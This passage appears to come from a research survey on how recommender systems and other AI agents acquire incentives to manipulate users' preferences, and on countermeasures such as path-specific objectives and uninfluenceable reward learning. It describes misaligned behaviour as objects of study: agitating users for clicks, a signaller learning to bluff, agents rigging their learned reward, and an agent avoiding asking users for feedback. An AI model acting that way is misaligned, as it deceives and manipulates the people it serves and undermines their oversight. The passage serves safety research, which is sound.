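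In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman (2021), *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of the design, the researcher Koen Holtman describes a recommender that lines up five posts for a user, who leaves at the first one they don't click. The chance of a click is 50 percent for a post about cats and 40 percent for a first post about pandas, but anyone who clicks on a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so a recommender scored on real clicks shows pandas. A frozen model gives every panda post a 40 percent chance and predicts only 0.66 clicks for the series, so a recommender scored on its predictions shows cats.

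Everitt and colleagues require the model to predict what the original user would click, ignoring any changes of opinion caused by earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. This works in the panda example because the first panda post has a 40 percent chance of a click, and the user's fondness for pandas develops later.

Training the frozen model on users who each saw one post doesn't work in the two-post example, because a single post changes the user's mood before the user decides whether to click. The model would learn that political posts get 0.8 clicks. The correct figure is 0.3, which can't be obtained from the records. The recommender would therefore go back to agitating everyone, even though the diagram of the new objective contains no path through mood.

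Carey's later version of the design scores the clicks a user would give after seeing "inert" posts, which leave preferences unchanged. The thesis acknowledges that nobody can observe these hypothetical clicks and no experiment could reveal them without further assumptions. It cites 2022 work on recommenders by Carroll and colleagues for one set of assumptions that would let designers infer the clicks from long records of a user's behaviour.

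Holtman also doubts that a recommender could, in practice, build an accurate model of one person's original opinions from that person's clicks alone. Real systems pool data from many users, which makes it harder to distinguish opinions people already had from those they picked up on the site. Learning from one post per user would keep the two separate, but it would leave much less training data and might make the recommendations worse.

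Even an accurate model is limited by the preferences it fixes in place, and it could produce the same reward lock-in as in Bob's case. The design also keeps the arrow from posts to opinions, so the system can still change people's opinions as a side effect. After Armstrong and Gorman raised this objection, the authors renamed the control incentive an "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish influence that helps raise the score from influence that is only a side effect.

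### When the diagram is wrong

The path test's result depends on the diagram, and data may be unable to show that the diagram is wrong. Suppose a modeller leaves out the arrow from mood to clicks in the two-post example. In the new diagram, political posts cause both agitation and clicks, but agitation has no effect on clicks. This diagram fits the records perfectly whatever mix of posts the recommender shows, because the post completely determines the mood. But it has no path through mood to clicks, so the test wrongly finds that the recommender has no incentive to change users' moods. Everitt and colleagues use a pair of diagrams related in the same way to show that matching the data under every policy is not enough to identify incentives. To find the error, someone would have to change users' moods by means other than the posts and see whether their clicks changed.

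A modeller can also leave out a whole variable. A single arrow from posts to clicks correctly summarises the two-post example, but it omits mood, so the test can't be applied to it. Designers know some arrows for certain because they choose what the system observes and how it is scored, but they know much less about the part of the diagram that describes people.

Whether there is an incentive to control the future state of the world can depend on which part of a program counts as the agent, even though the program does the same thing either way. Carey considers a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate the future reward from each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent and the reward is its score, the future state lies on a path to the score, and the agent may have an incentive to control it. If the agent is only the component that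 picks the highest estimate, the score is the estimate itself, so the future state is a side effect and the agent has no incentive to control it.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues find a similar problem in actor-critic systems, in which one component chooses actions and another learns to score them. The action-choosing component behaves as if it were trying to control the world, even though the diagram has no path from the world to its score. As with the badly trained click model, the score was learned from the effects of past actions. A missing path is therefore reassuring only if the score wasn't derived from data in which the influence had already been rewarded.

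### Many decisions and many agents

The theorems cover a single decision, but real recommender systems make many, often about the same person. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision test to such systems. One is to hold all the other decisions fixed, and the other is to treat the agent's entire policy as one decision.

Incentives can be analyzed one decision at a time, with the others held fixed, or with all the decisions treated as one. Both methods can mislead. Suppose a user's opinion shifts only if Monday's and Tuesday's posts are both political, and the shift brings more clicks later in the week. If Tuesday's post is fixed as neutral, Monday's post can't shift the opinion, so the first method finds no incentive. The same is true of Tuesday's post if Monday's is neutral. Treating the two posts as one decision reveals the incentive but doesn't show which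 post it belongs to. The second method is probably safer for auditing a long series of small nudges, because analyzing each nudge separately could miss the incentive entirely.

Treating the policy as one decision works only when there is a single agent. On a real platform, creators may make more political posts once they notice that the recommender favours such posts, and users may become wary. Multi-agent influence diagrams, introduced by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, can represent these reactions because they give each agent its own decisions and scores. Structural causal games add counterfactuals. The single-decision theorem doesn't automatically extend to these frameworks, but according to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, the single-decision test remains valid if nothing else adapts to the hypothetical change. They also report a complete graphical test for an agent that makes several decisions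 and remembers enough of its past, but it is a test of which information is worth having rather than which variables are worth controlling.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the models themselves. Their structural causal decision models can limit which actions are available in a given situation. For example, a recommender can show only the posts it has. The models also allow inputs with no assigned probabilities, so a modeller can connect small models into a larger one. A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time and can include how an agent forms memories. One example is a consumer who forms habits, so the framework can represent tastes that change with experience. The paper covers a single agent and leaves interacting agents for later work. The framework is designed to represent and solve decision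 problems, so a designer using it to model years of recommendations would still need a test for incentives that applies to repeated decisions.

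## Objectives that ignore effects passing through people's preferences

When a system could gain by changing what people want, its designers can exclude that gain from its objective. The frozen preference model does this for one kind of recommender, and Farquhar and colleagues generalize the idea. Their path-specific objective scores an action only on effects that do not pass through a protected part of the world, such as the user's preferences.

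### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call the part of the world that needs this protection delicate state. A state is delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm). The current opinions of an app's user are delicate. The temperature of a greenhouse is manipulable but not subtle, since the designers of its heating system can write down the right range. The opinions a user held before opening the app are subtle but not manipulable, since the app can't change the past.

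The paper gives five reasons why a state can be subtle. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with political views, or there may be one that designers do not trust themselves to describe. A reward can also be unenforceable if the state is the machinery that delivers it, because a system that alters the machinery may switch off the penalty for doing so. The reward might be illegal, for example if the state is a share price and steering it would be market manipulation. Finally, designers may leave a state out of the reward because of how they have divided up the work, much as a society may ask judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences. For people's preferences, the first two reasons probably matter most.

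Leaving a delicate state out of the reward does not protect it, as the two-post example showed. The method therefore divides the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, and changes how the system evaluates its effects on Z.

Anything the designers leave out of Z remains a possible target. In the version of the two-post example where the political post makes users both angry and afraid, either feeling alone keeps the click rate at 0.8. If the designers include only anger in Z, the political post still scores 0.8 because of the fear, and the recommender still shows it. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. It is also a technical decision, since the designers must draw a causal graph of the user and observe at least part of the user's psychological state.

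### Scoring actions as if preferences had followed a default course

The designers first choose a default action, ā, and a policy, π, that the system expects to follow at later steps. They then work out how the delicate state would develop after the default action. The result is written Z_ā. Finally, they score each available action a by the total reward, U, that would follow if everything else responded to a while the delicate state developed as it would have under ā:

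score(a) = E[ U_(π, a, Z_ā) ].

This approach builds on Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of a path-specific effect. One selects which arrows in the causal graph may carry an action's effect, and every other arrow behaves as if the default action had been taken. The action's path-specific effect is its score, computed this way, minus the default action's score. The default's score is the same for every action, so subtracting it doesn't change which action scores highest.

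In the two-post example, with the neutral post as the default, the political post scores 0.3 and the neutral post scores 0.5, the same as the frozen model's predictions. The path-specific effect of the political post is therefore −0.2, and the recommender picks the neutral post.

The proof that no incentive remains uses a modified causal model in which the delicate state follows Z_ā whatever the agent does. An agent that maximizes the path-specific objective in the real world behaves like one that maximizes ordinary reward in the modified model. In that model, no arrows lead into the delicate state from the agent's actions or the robust state, so no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state. By the path test of Everitt and colleagues, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The test covers a single decision, so the method fixes a policy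 for the later steps.

The theorem rules out an incentive to change the delicate state, but the system may still change it as a side effect. It may even change it more than a system with an ordinary objective would, because the path-specific objective also ignores ways the change makes the system perform worse. Suppose agitated users click on the political post with probability 0.4 and calm users with probability 0.9, while everyone clicks on the neutral post with probability 0.5. An ordinary recommender shows the neutral post, because the political post would agitate users and get fewer clicks. Under the path-specific objective, the political post scores 0.9, the click rate for calm users, so the recommender shows it, agitates everyone and gets a real click rate of 0.4.

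A penalty on influence has a different weakness, which Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*. A system penalized for moving a user's preferences away from a baseline has a reason to stop the user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to change the user's preferences or to hold them in place.

### The barging example

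Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there too late and earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can clear the way by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself. The person's position is the delicate state, and the objective treats it as unchanged.

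If the person's position is held at "on the path", taking the short path earns nothing even after barging, so the path-specific agent goes the long way. The last column below shows what each agent would earn if the designers had thought to subtract 11 points for pushing someone into the river.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
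| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10 percent chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In this simple setting, the charge alone would solve the problem. The example represents cases where nobody can write the charge down, and where the designers accept a lower measured reward because the measure leaves out something they care about.

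The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident. At its next decision the person is already in the river, so the objective holds their position fixed there, and the agent takes the short path, which scores 10. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an agent that still went the long way would score lower and help nobody. But the objective would also give the agent no reason to pull the person out, even if it could. Similarly, a recommender with this objective would adapt to a user who had become agitated for some other reason, and would gain nothing by calming them down.

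Two small games show that the objective also removes the incentive for good influence. In the first, the "war game" in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who can't see its strength then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak signaller is retreating. Since the opponent attacks only those who retreat, a weak signaller gets 1 point for honestly retreating and 2 for bluffing by defending. With ordinary training the signaller learned to bluff, but when the researchers removed its influence on the opponent's decision during training, it learned to be honest.

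In the second game, the signaller knows a number and earns points only through the opponent's guess. It usually does best if the opponent guesses right, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading them. When its influence on the opponent was removed from the objective, nothing the signaller did could affect its score, so it learned nothing. A tutoring program whose designers treated pupils' understanding as delicate would have much the same problem. A different method, which checked each candidate policy and rejected the deceptive ones, learned the best honest policy in both games. But it needed a safe policy to start from, and it tested every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

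### Choosing the default course

Defining an incentive doesn't require a default, but removing the incentive this way does, and a bad default can bring back the original behaviour. If the default in the two-post example is the political post, the objective is calculated as if the user were agitated whatever the recommender does. The political post then scores 0.8 and the neutral one 0.5, so the recommender shows everyone the political post and agitates them, even though it has no incentive to control their mood.

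More generally, suppose the default policy shows the political post with probability q. The objective then assumes that a user is agitated with probability q, so the political post scores

0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q,

and the neutral post still scores 0.5. The recommender chooses the political post whenever q is greater than 0.4. Even a default that picks posts at random, with q = 0.5, gives the political post 0.55 and leads to the same result as no protection at all.

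Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default course. A reading app used by a child who currently loves picture books shows how they differ over a year:

| Method | Assumed course of preferences | When it is suitable | The child's assumed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen under a trusted policy | Designers can simulate the person and the system well | Those the child would develop with a librarian's reading list |
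| State baseline | What a rule about natural change predicts | Designers know how preferences usually develop | Those typical of a child who is a year older |
| Fixed state | The recorded preferences, held constant | Designers can record the preferences and expect little change | A continuing love of picture books |

The authors consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three. It is also the most demanding, because the designers need a model of how a person would have developed under a policy the system is not following. The fixed state needs no such model, but it has the same weakness as any baseline that ignores how people change on their own.

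How often the designers update the fixed state also matters. In the barging example, the agent uses the person's current position at each decision, so it can respond to an accident. If a recommender does the same with preferences, any shift it has already caused becomes the starting point for its next decision. The system still has no incentive to cause the shift, but its objective no longer takes into account what the person used to want. Holding the preferences at their first recorded values avoids this but risks reward lock-in.

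Whichever method they use, designers must make sure the assumed course doesn't depend on the action the system is considering or on anything that action affects. Otherwise the action can affect the score through the assumed course, and the incentive may return. Farquhar and colleagues add that the assumed course must not depend on the policy the system is currently learning either, because the usual guarantees that training will settle on a solution would no longer apply.

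A precursor of the method took the default from the system's own behaviour. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor (2016) formalizes an idea of Chris Olah's with two copies of the system's decision. The first copy determines the ignored variable, and the second determines everything else. A policy is optimal if, when it governs the first copy, no other policy would do better than it in the second.

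In Taylor's main example, an AI can make ten paperclips, which causes people to press its shutdown button, or it can shut down at once, in which case nobody presses it. If the button is pressed, the AI scores 10 for having shut down and 0 for having made paperclips. If not, it scores one point per paperclip. Whichever action the AI settles on, the other looks better once it takes the state of the button as given. The only solution is to choose between the two with equal probability, since each then scores 5. (The AI can also press the button itself, or destroy it and make nine paperclips, but neither is worth doing.)

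This approach has a more serious problem, which the two-post example shows. If the recommender shows everyone the neutral post, all users are calm, and the neutral post scores higher, 0.5 to 0.3. If it shows everyone the political post, all users are agitated, and the political post scores higher, 0.8 to 0.5. Both policies are optimal by Taylor's definition, so a recommender that already agitates its users can keep doing so and still count as optimal. An independent default avoids this problem as long as it does not itself agitate too many people.

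A reply, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, proposed such a separate distribution for the ignored variable. One comment on it describes a loophole that arises because the formula conditions on the ignored variable instead of intervening on it. In the two-post example, a recommender scored on its click rate among users who stay calm could raise that rate by agitating everyone who was not going to click. A path-specific objective closes the loophole because it depends on what each user would do if an intervention had set their mood.

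### What experiments cannot reveal

In the two-post example, the records don't include the click rate of calm users who see the political post, but an experiment could measure it by keeping users calm some other way. With several steps, even experiments that could set any variable would generally not be enough.

Suppose a news site can show new users either its front page, which is the default, or a quiz. In trials, one third of users subscribe to the site's newsletter after seeing the front page and two thirds after taking the quiz. The designers are happy to gain subscribers, so they treat subscribing as part of the robust state. But the newsletter gives every subscriber a taste for political stories, and the designers treat that taste as delicate. Later the site publishes a political feature. Only subscribers hear about it, and only people with the taste read it. The site earns one point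 per reader.

To score the quiz, the designers must combine the subscription each user would have after the quiz with the taste that user would have had after the front page. Only people who would subscribe in both cases then count as readers. The trials don't show how many such people there are, because each user saw only one version. Two quite different populations fit the results:

- In the first, one third of users subscribe only after the front page and two thirds only after the quiz. Nobody would subscribe in both cases, so the quiz scores 0.
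- In the second, one third subscribe in both cases, one third only after the quiz and one third never. The quiz scores 1/3.

The front page scores 1/3 in both populations. If the quiz also earns an average of 0.1 points by itself, it scores 0.1 in the first population and about 0.43 in the second. The front page is therefore the right choice in the first population and the quiz in the second, but the designers cannot determine by any experiment which population they have. The proportions come from a pair of models that *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses to prove the general result.

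Avin and colleagues call a variable like the subscription a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has to behave in two different ways. It behaves as if the user took the quiz along the direct route to the score, and as if the user saw the front page along the route through tastes. More generally, a recanting witness is a variable that the action affects by a route that counts, and that affects the outcome both by a route that counts and by one that the objective ignores. In a model whose noise terms are independent, experiments can identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no such variable. In a medical example from the same paper, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Experiments therefore can't determine how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed at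 the level it would have had without AZT.

The two-post example contains no recanting witness, but almost any realistic multi-step model of a recommender contains one, because the robust state after the first step affects later rewards both directly and through the user's preferences.

Further assumptions can supply the missing information. If the designers of the news site assume that the quiz never puts off anyone who would otherwise have subscribed, only the second population is possible. In a simulation, they can run the same user twice with the same random noise and observe both outcomes. Avin and colleagues note that the problem disappears in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, but people's responses to media are unlikely to be that simple.

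Statisticians have proposed replacing the unknowable quantity with a similar one that they can estimate from data. In *Recanting twins*, Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024) keep the recanting witness for one route and use a random draw from its distribution, its "twin", for the other. For the news site, this means pairing each quiz-taker with the taste of a randomly chosen user who saw the front page. The chance that the quiz-taker subscribes and the other user has the taste is 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9, in both populations. Vo and colleagues developed the method to study how treatments work, and applied it to opioid use disorder among patients with chronic pain. A designer who used it would get a definite number, but that number would describe pairs of similar people instead of one person under two conditions.

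Farquhar and colleagues concede that their approximations will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that even inaccurate ones remove the incentive to influence the delicate state, because none leaves a path to it from the action. If the news site assumes the wrong population, it may greet its users in the wrong way, but it gains nothing by changing their tastes. A later method, described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), needs no estimate of the default course. It removes an agent's incentive to control later states by training it only on immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of each action's usefulness, although the agent can still gain by flattering users within a single answer.

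### Learning what people want while acting

Some systems have no fixed reward function and learn what people want while acting on what they have learned so far. Such a system may be able to raise its score by steering its learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve. For example, an assistant that asks its users what they want can influence what it learns by choosing whom to ask and when.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit a system's influence over the reward function it learns. Let h be the complete history of the system's actions and observations, and P(R | h) the probability that the learning process gives to the reward function R after that history. The average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected reward function, e(h). The process is unriggable if, from any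 point onwards, the average of e(h) over possible futures is the same for every policy. The system then can't shift what it learns in a preferred direction on average.

The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on what the environment is like, and the system merely finds out which environment it is in. Writing μ for a possible environment, this means that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

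where the sum runs over all possible environments. The system's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but not which reward function is right in a given μ.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking is easier and yields a reward of 10, while medicine yields 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

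The child will even give up reward to rig the answer. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by either standard: the reward for being a banker falls from 10 to 9, and the reward for being a doctor also falls by a point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a loss like this one, which lowers its reward under every reward function it might learn.

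Now suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the parents would disagree half the time, and then the choice of parent decides the career, so the process is influenceable. The child can't exploit this without knowing the answers in advance, but in other cases an agent can exploit its influence. In one, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to try to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

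Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse is not strictly true, but for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected reward functions and so the same optimal behaviour. The constructed process may have strange goals. In the example of the parents who answer independently, when both would answer "banker", the correct reward under the constructed process is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which is not what either parent said. This equivalence does not make the chess player's behaviour acceptable.

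Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells a system to maximize whatever reward will be written in an envelope in an hour. The system can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been written if nobody had switched the system on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. The system has to estimate what would have happened under a default policy, as it does with a path-specific objective. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat this method as a special case of theirs, in which the delicate state is the process that determines the reward.

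Experiments in a small grid compared an ordinary learner with one that used this counterfactual method. The agent could walk to a parent and ask, collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or collect a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). It lost 0.1 for each step. The default policy was to ask the mother, so the researchers treated her answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
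|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner could predict the answer but avoided asking for it. Until it asked, its learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so it valued taking the money at 4.9. An assistant with the same flaw might avoid asking its users whether they were happy with its work.

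Carroll and colleagues call a person "uninfluenceable" if no available policy can alter that person's development. Here, the word describes a learning process. A system with an uninfluenceable learning process may still change people a great deal, but it can't change what counts as success by doing so.

That protection makes later correction difficult. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the system is running, because the system may be able to influence their changes. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore define much of it rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking someone and whose answer is correct.

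## Influence as a side effect

A system that gains nothing by changing people may still change them. To see how, change one number in the two-post example, so that calm users click on the political post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3:

| | User agitated | User calm |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Neutral post | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A path-specific recommender scores each post as if the user stayed calm, so it gives the political post 0.6 and the neutral post 0.5. It shows everyone the political post, and everyone ends up agitated. The recommender has no incentive to control mood, but one that maximized clicks would show the same post, so removing the incentive leaves users just as agitated.

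The political post gets 0.3 more clicks than the neutral post, 0.1 from calm users' interest in the subject and 0.2 from agitation. A path-specific objective excludes the part due to agitation. This changes the recommender's choice only if the political post would otherwise get fewer clicks than the neutral one, as in the original example. Here the recommender still chooses the political post, because it gets 0.1 more clicks even without agitation.

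A real audience would probably contain both types of user. Suppose 40 percent of calm users click on political posts with probability 0.6, the rest click with probability 0.3, and the recommender can tell the two groups apart. An ordinary recommender agitates everyone, while a path-specific one agitates only the 40 percent who would have chosen politics anyway. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more serious version in which the content that most interests a user, given their current view of the world, also happens to radicalize them.

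Carey defines an "impact incentive" to cover influence whether or not it helps the score. A variable W has one, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π can move it more than some threshold c from its baseline value:

δ( W_π(ε), W_π′(ε) ) > c for some values ε of the noise,

where δ is a measure of distance. Because the noise is the same on both sides, this definition would detect the system that reversed every user's coin toss, which a comparison of distributions missed. It does need a baseline, though, and its graphical test rules out very little. A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever the decision can affect both the variable and the score, even if the variable has no effect on the score. Almost anything a useful system can influence meets that condition.

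### Stability

Removing a system's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the system safe only if its side effects on that state are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if unmotivated side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily with the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet.

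They also borrow a distinction from computer security between accidents and deliberate attacks. Making users type out a phrase before a program deletes their files makes accidental deletion unlikely, but it won't stop a saboteur. A secret password would guard against both. Path-specific objectives are meant for states that, like the files protected only by the typed phrase, are safe from accidents but not from deliberate attack.

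Mood is not stable in either version of the two-post example, because a political post agitates users regardless of why the recommender shows it. The path-specific recommender protected users in the original version only because calm users happened to prefer the neutral post.

One example of ordinary behaviour with a bad result is enough to show that a state is unstable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) cite psychological research in which people were more likely to believe a fake news story after reading it once, and more likely still after reading it again. The research did not find this effect for extremely implausible statements. A news app that repeats popular headlines could therefore spread false beliefs even if it gains nothing from them.

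No single observation can establish stability in the same way. A delicate state is manipulable by definition, so some behaviour would harm it. The designers would have to show that a system pursuing its ordinary goal is unlikely to behave that way by chance. Their evidence might no longer apply if the goal, content or audience changed. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that proving stability is "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

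They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. They note that most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. But there is some evidence against relying on this. Krueger and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 American internet users in which greater use of social media and search engines was associated with more exposure to opposing views, but also with greater ideological distance between users. The study suggests that competing influences may not be enough to hold opinions steady, though it doesn't show that the websites caused the distance.

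### Hidden incentives

Whether a system acts on an incentive can depend on how its designers train it. Krueger and colleagues studied this for what they call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Such shifts are sometimes desirable, as when a good collision alarm prevents many of the crashes it predicts. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in chatbots, where small changes in a user's prompt can change the reply, which then changes the next prompt.

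Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, making users predictable would improve a recommender's accuracy, so the incentive to do so is present. But if the recommender learns only from the accuracy of its latest prediction, it never learns from its later effects on users, and the incentive stays hidden.

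A change of training method can reveal an incentive to influence users. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel, and every few steps copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. A recommender whose users have become more predictable scores higher on accuracy than the others, so it gets copied. The designers still measure only accuracy, but their selection process rewards influence that the individual learners could not detect.

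Krueger and colleagues tested this with two very simple tasks. In one, a program guesses two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best guess for both. Guessing more than 0.5 for one of them increases the error now but makes the other number less variable at the next step. In the second task, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
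|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the agent's current reward and subtracts 1 from its next one. The researchers set the agent to value only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure here because the agent is giving up current reward to improve its future environment. Agents given ordinary training almost always passed both tests, but those given population-based training often failed them, especially with large populations and frequent copying.

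A learner can mistake a correlation for an effect and then behave as if it had an incentive to shape its future, even when it is trained to value only immediate reward. One such Q-learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although defecting would have earned more immediate reward whichever it had done before. Its policy changed only occasionally, so it usually cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting. Its records therefore tended to link cooperation with a reward of 0 and defection with −0.5. The failure may be rare, because the researchers had to give the agent a particular starting memory and state to produce it, and without them the agent always learned to defect.

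Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner changes its users, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage when the selection process compares them. In the simple tasks, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

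Retraining can also hide a system's influence from the people who run it. Research on performative prediction studies models that change the data they are meant to predict. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the data it has helped to produce. According to *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026), this is not necessarily the model that performs best once its effect on the data is included. A recommender that has agitated all its users may predict their clicks very well, so steady accuracy does not show that it hasn't influenced them.

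### Preference drift in a simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who like what they see return more often. After each recommendation, the simulation adds 0.003 to the user type's interest in the article's topic, then rescales all of that type's interests so that their squares add up to one, which lowers its interest in the other topics.

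Suppose a user type starts with an interest of 0.80 in sport and 0.60 in politics, and none in anything else. After 500 articles about sport, these interests are about 0.99 and 0.15. If the articles alternate between the two topics, the interests are about 0.74 and 0.67. Both feeds change the user's interests, but showing only the favourite topic changes them far more.

In this environment, population-based training made recommenders more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. The audience also changed faster, and usually came to consist almost entirely of one type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not help. The researchers think it doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the audience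 diverge, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation in 2022 to test path-specific objectives, running it for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. The recommenders still learned from clicks. The path-specific objective affected only the selection process, which scored the recommenders every ten steps as if users' interests had followed a default course. The researchers tried three defaults: users' starting interests, the interests users would develop under random recommendations, and a rule that made each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step.

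All three versions slowed the drift by similar amounts, though the random default did slightly better. They had little effect on accuracy or on changes in loyalty, and added less than 15 percent to training time. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and ended with more drift.

Even a recommender that picked topics at random shifted users' interests somewhat. Accurate recommenders caused faster drift because they repeatedly showed people their favourite topics. The path-specific objective stopped the selection process from favouring recommenders that benefited from drift, but it could not remove the drift caused by accurate recommendations.

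The simulation supports a warning in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) that even recommenders that don't plan ahead can cause systematic and undesirable shifts in preferences. But it assumes that people come to like whatever they see, so it can't be used to measure how unstable real preferences are. The researchers who ran it also didn't claim to know which changes in users' interests would be desirable.

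### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

The altered two-post recommender agitates its users because the post with the highest score is also the one that agitates them. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman made a broader objection to removing incentives in this way. Its general form has four steps:

1. The system's action affects both the delicate state and the score.
2. The delicate state can therefore carry information about the score, even if it has no effect on it.
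3. Optimization selects the actions with the highest scores.
4. It therefore also selects, again and again, the delicate states that go with high scores.

The argument shows that influence can be systematic without an incentive, but it doesn't follow that the influence will be harmful. If the recommender picks posts by coin toss while it gathers data, a user's mood carries about 0.007 bits of information about the path-specific score in the altered example and about 0.030 bits in the original. (One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.) But in the original example, high scores are associated with calm users, so optimization leaves people calm.

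The argument weakens the comparison with a puzzle box. Random fumbling is unlikely to open the box because it rarely applies the right pressure in the right places, but an optimizer can press the same spot every time.

Armstrong and Gorman's own example also involves learning. A mobile game uses a system that chooses opponents for new players and is designed to get them to spend money. It can match a beginner with an expert who carries an expensive weapon, so that the beginner loses, concludes that the weapon is the key to winning, and buys it. To prevent this, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

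This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, more expensive one that is no better. Players learn the same skills from either match, and with their original ranking they would buy the cheaper sword. The system gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword, although nothing stops it from doing so. Now replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace, which requires different skills:

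| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Equal | Sword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

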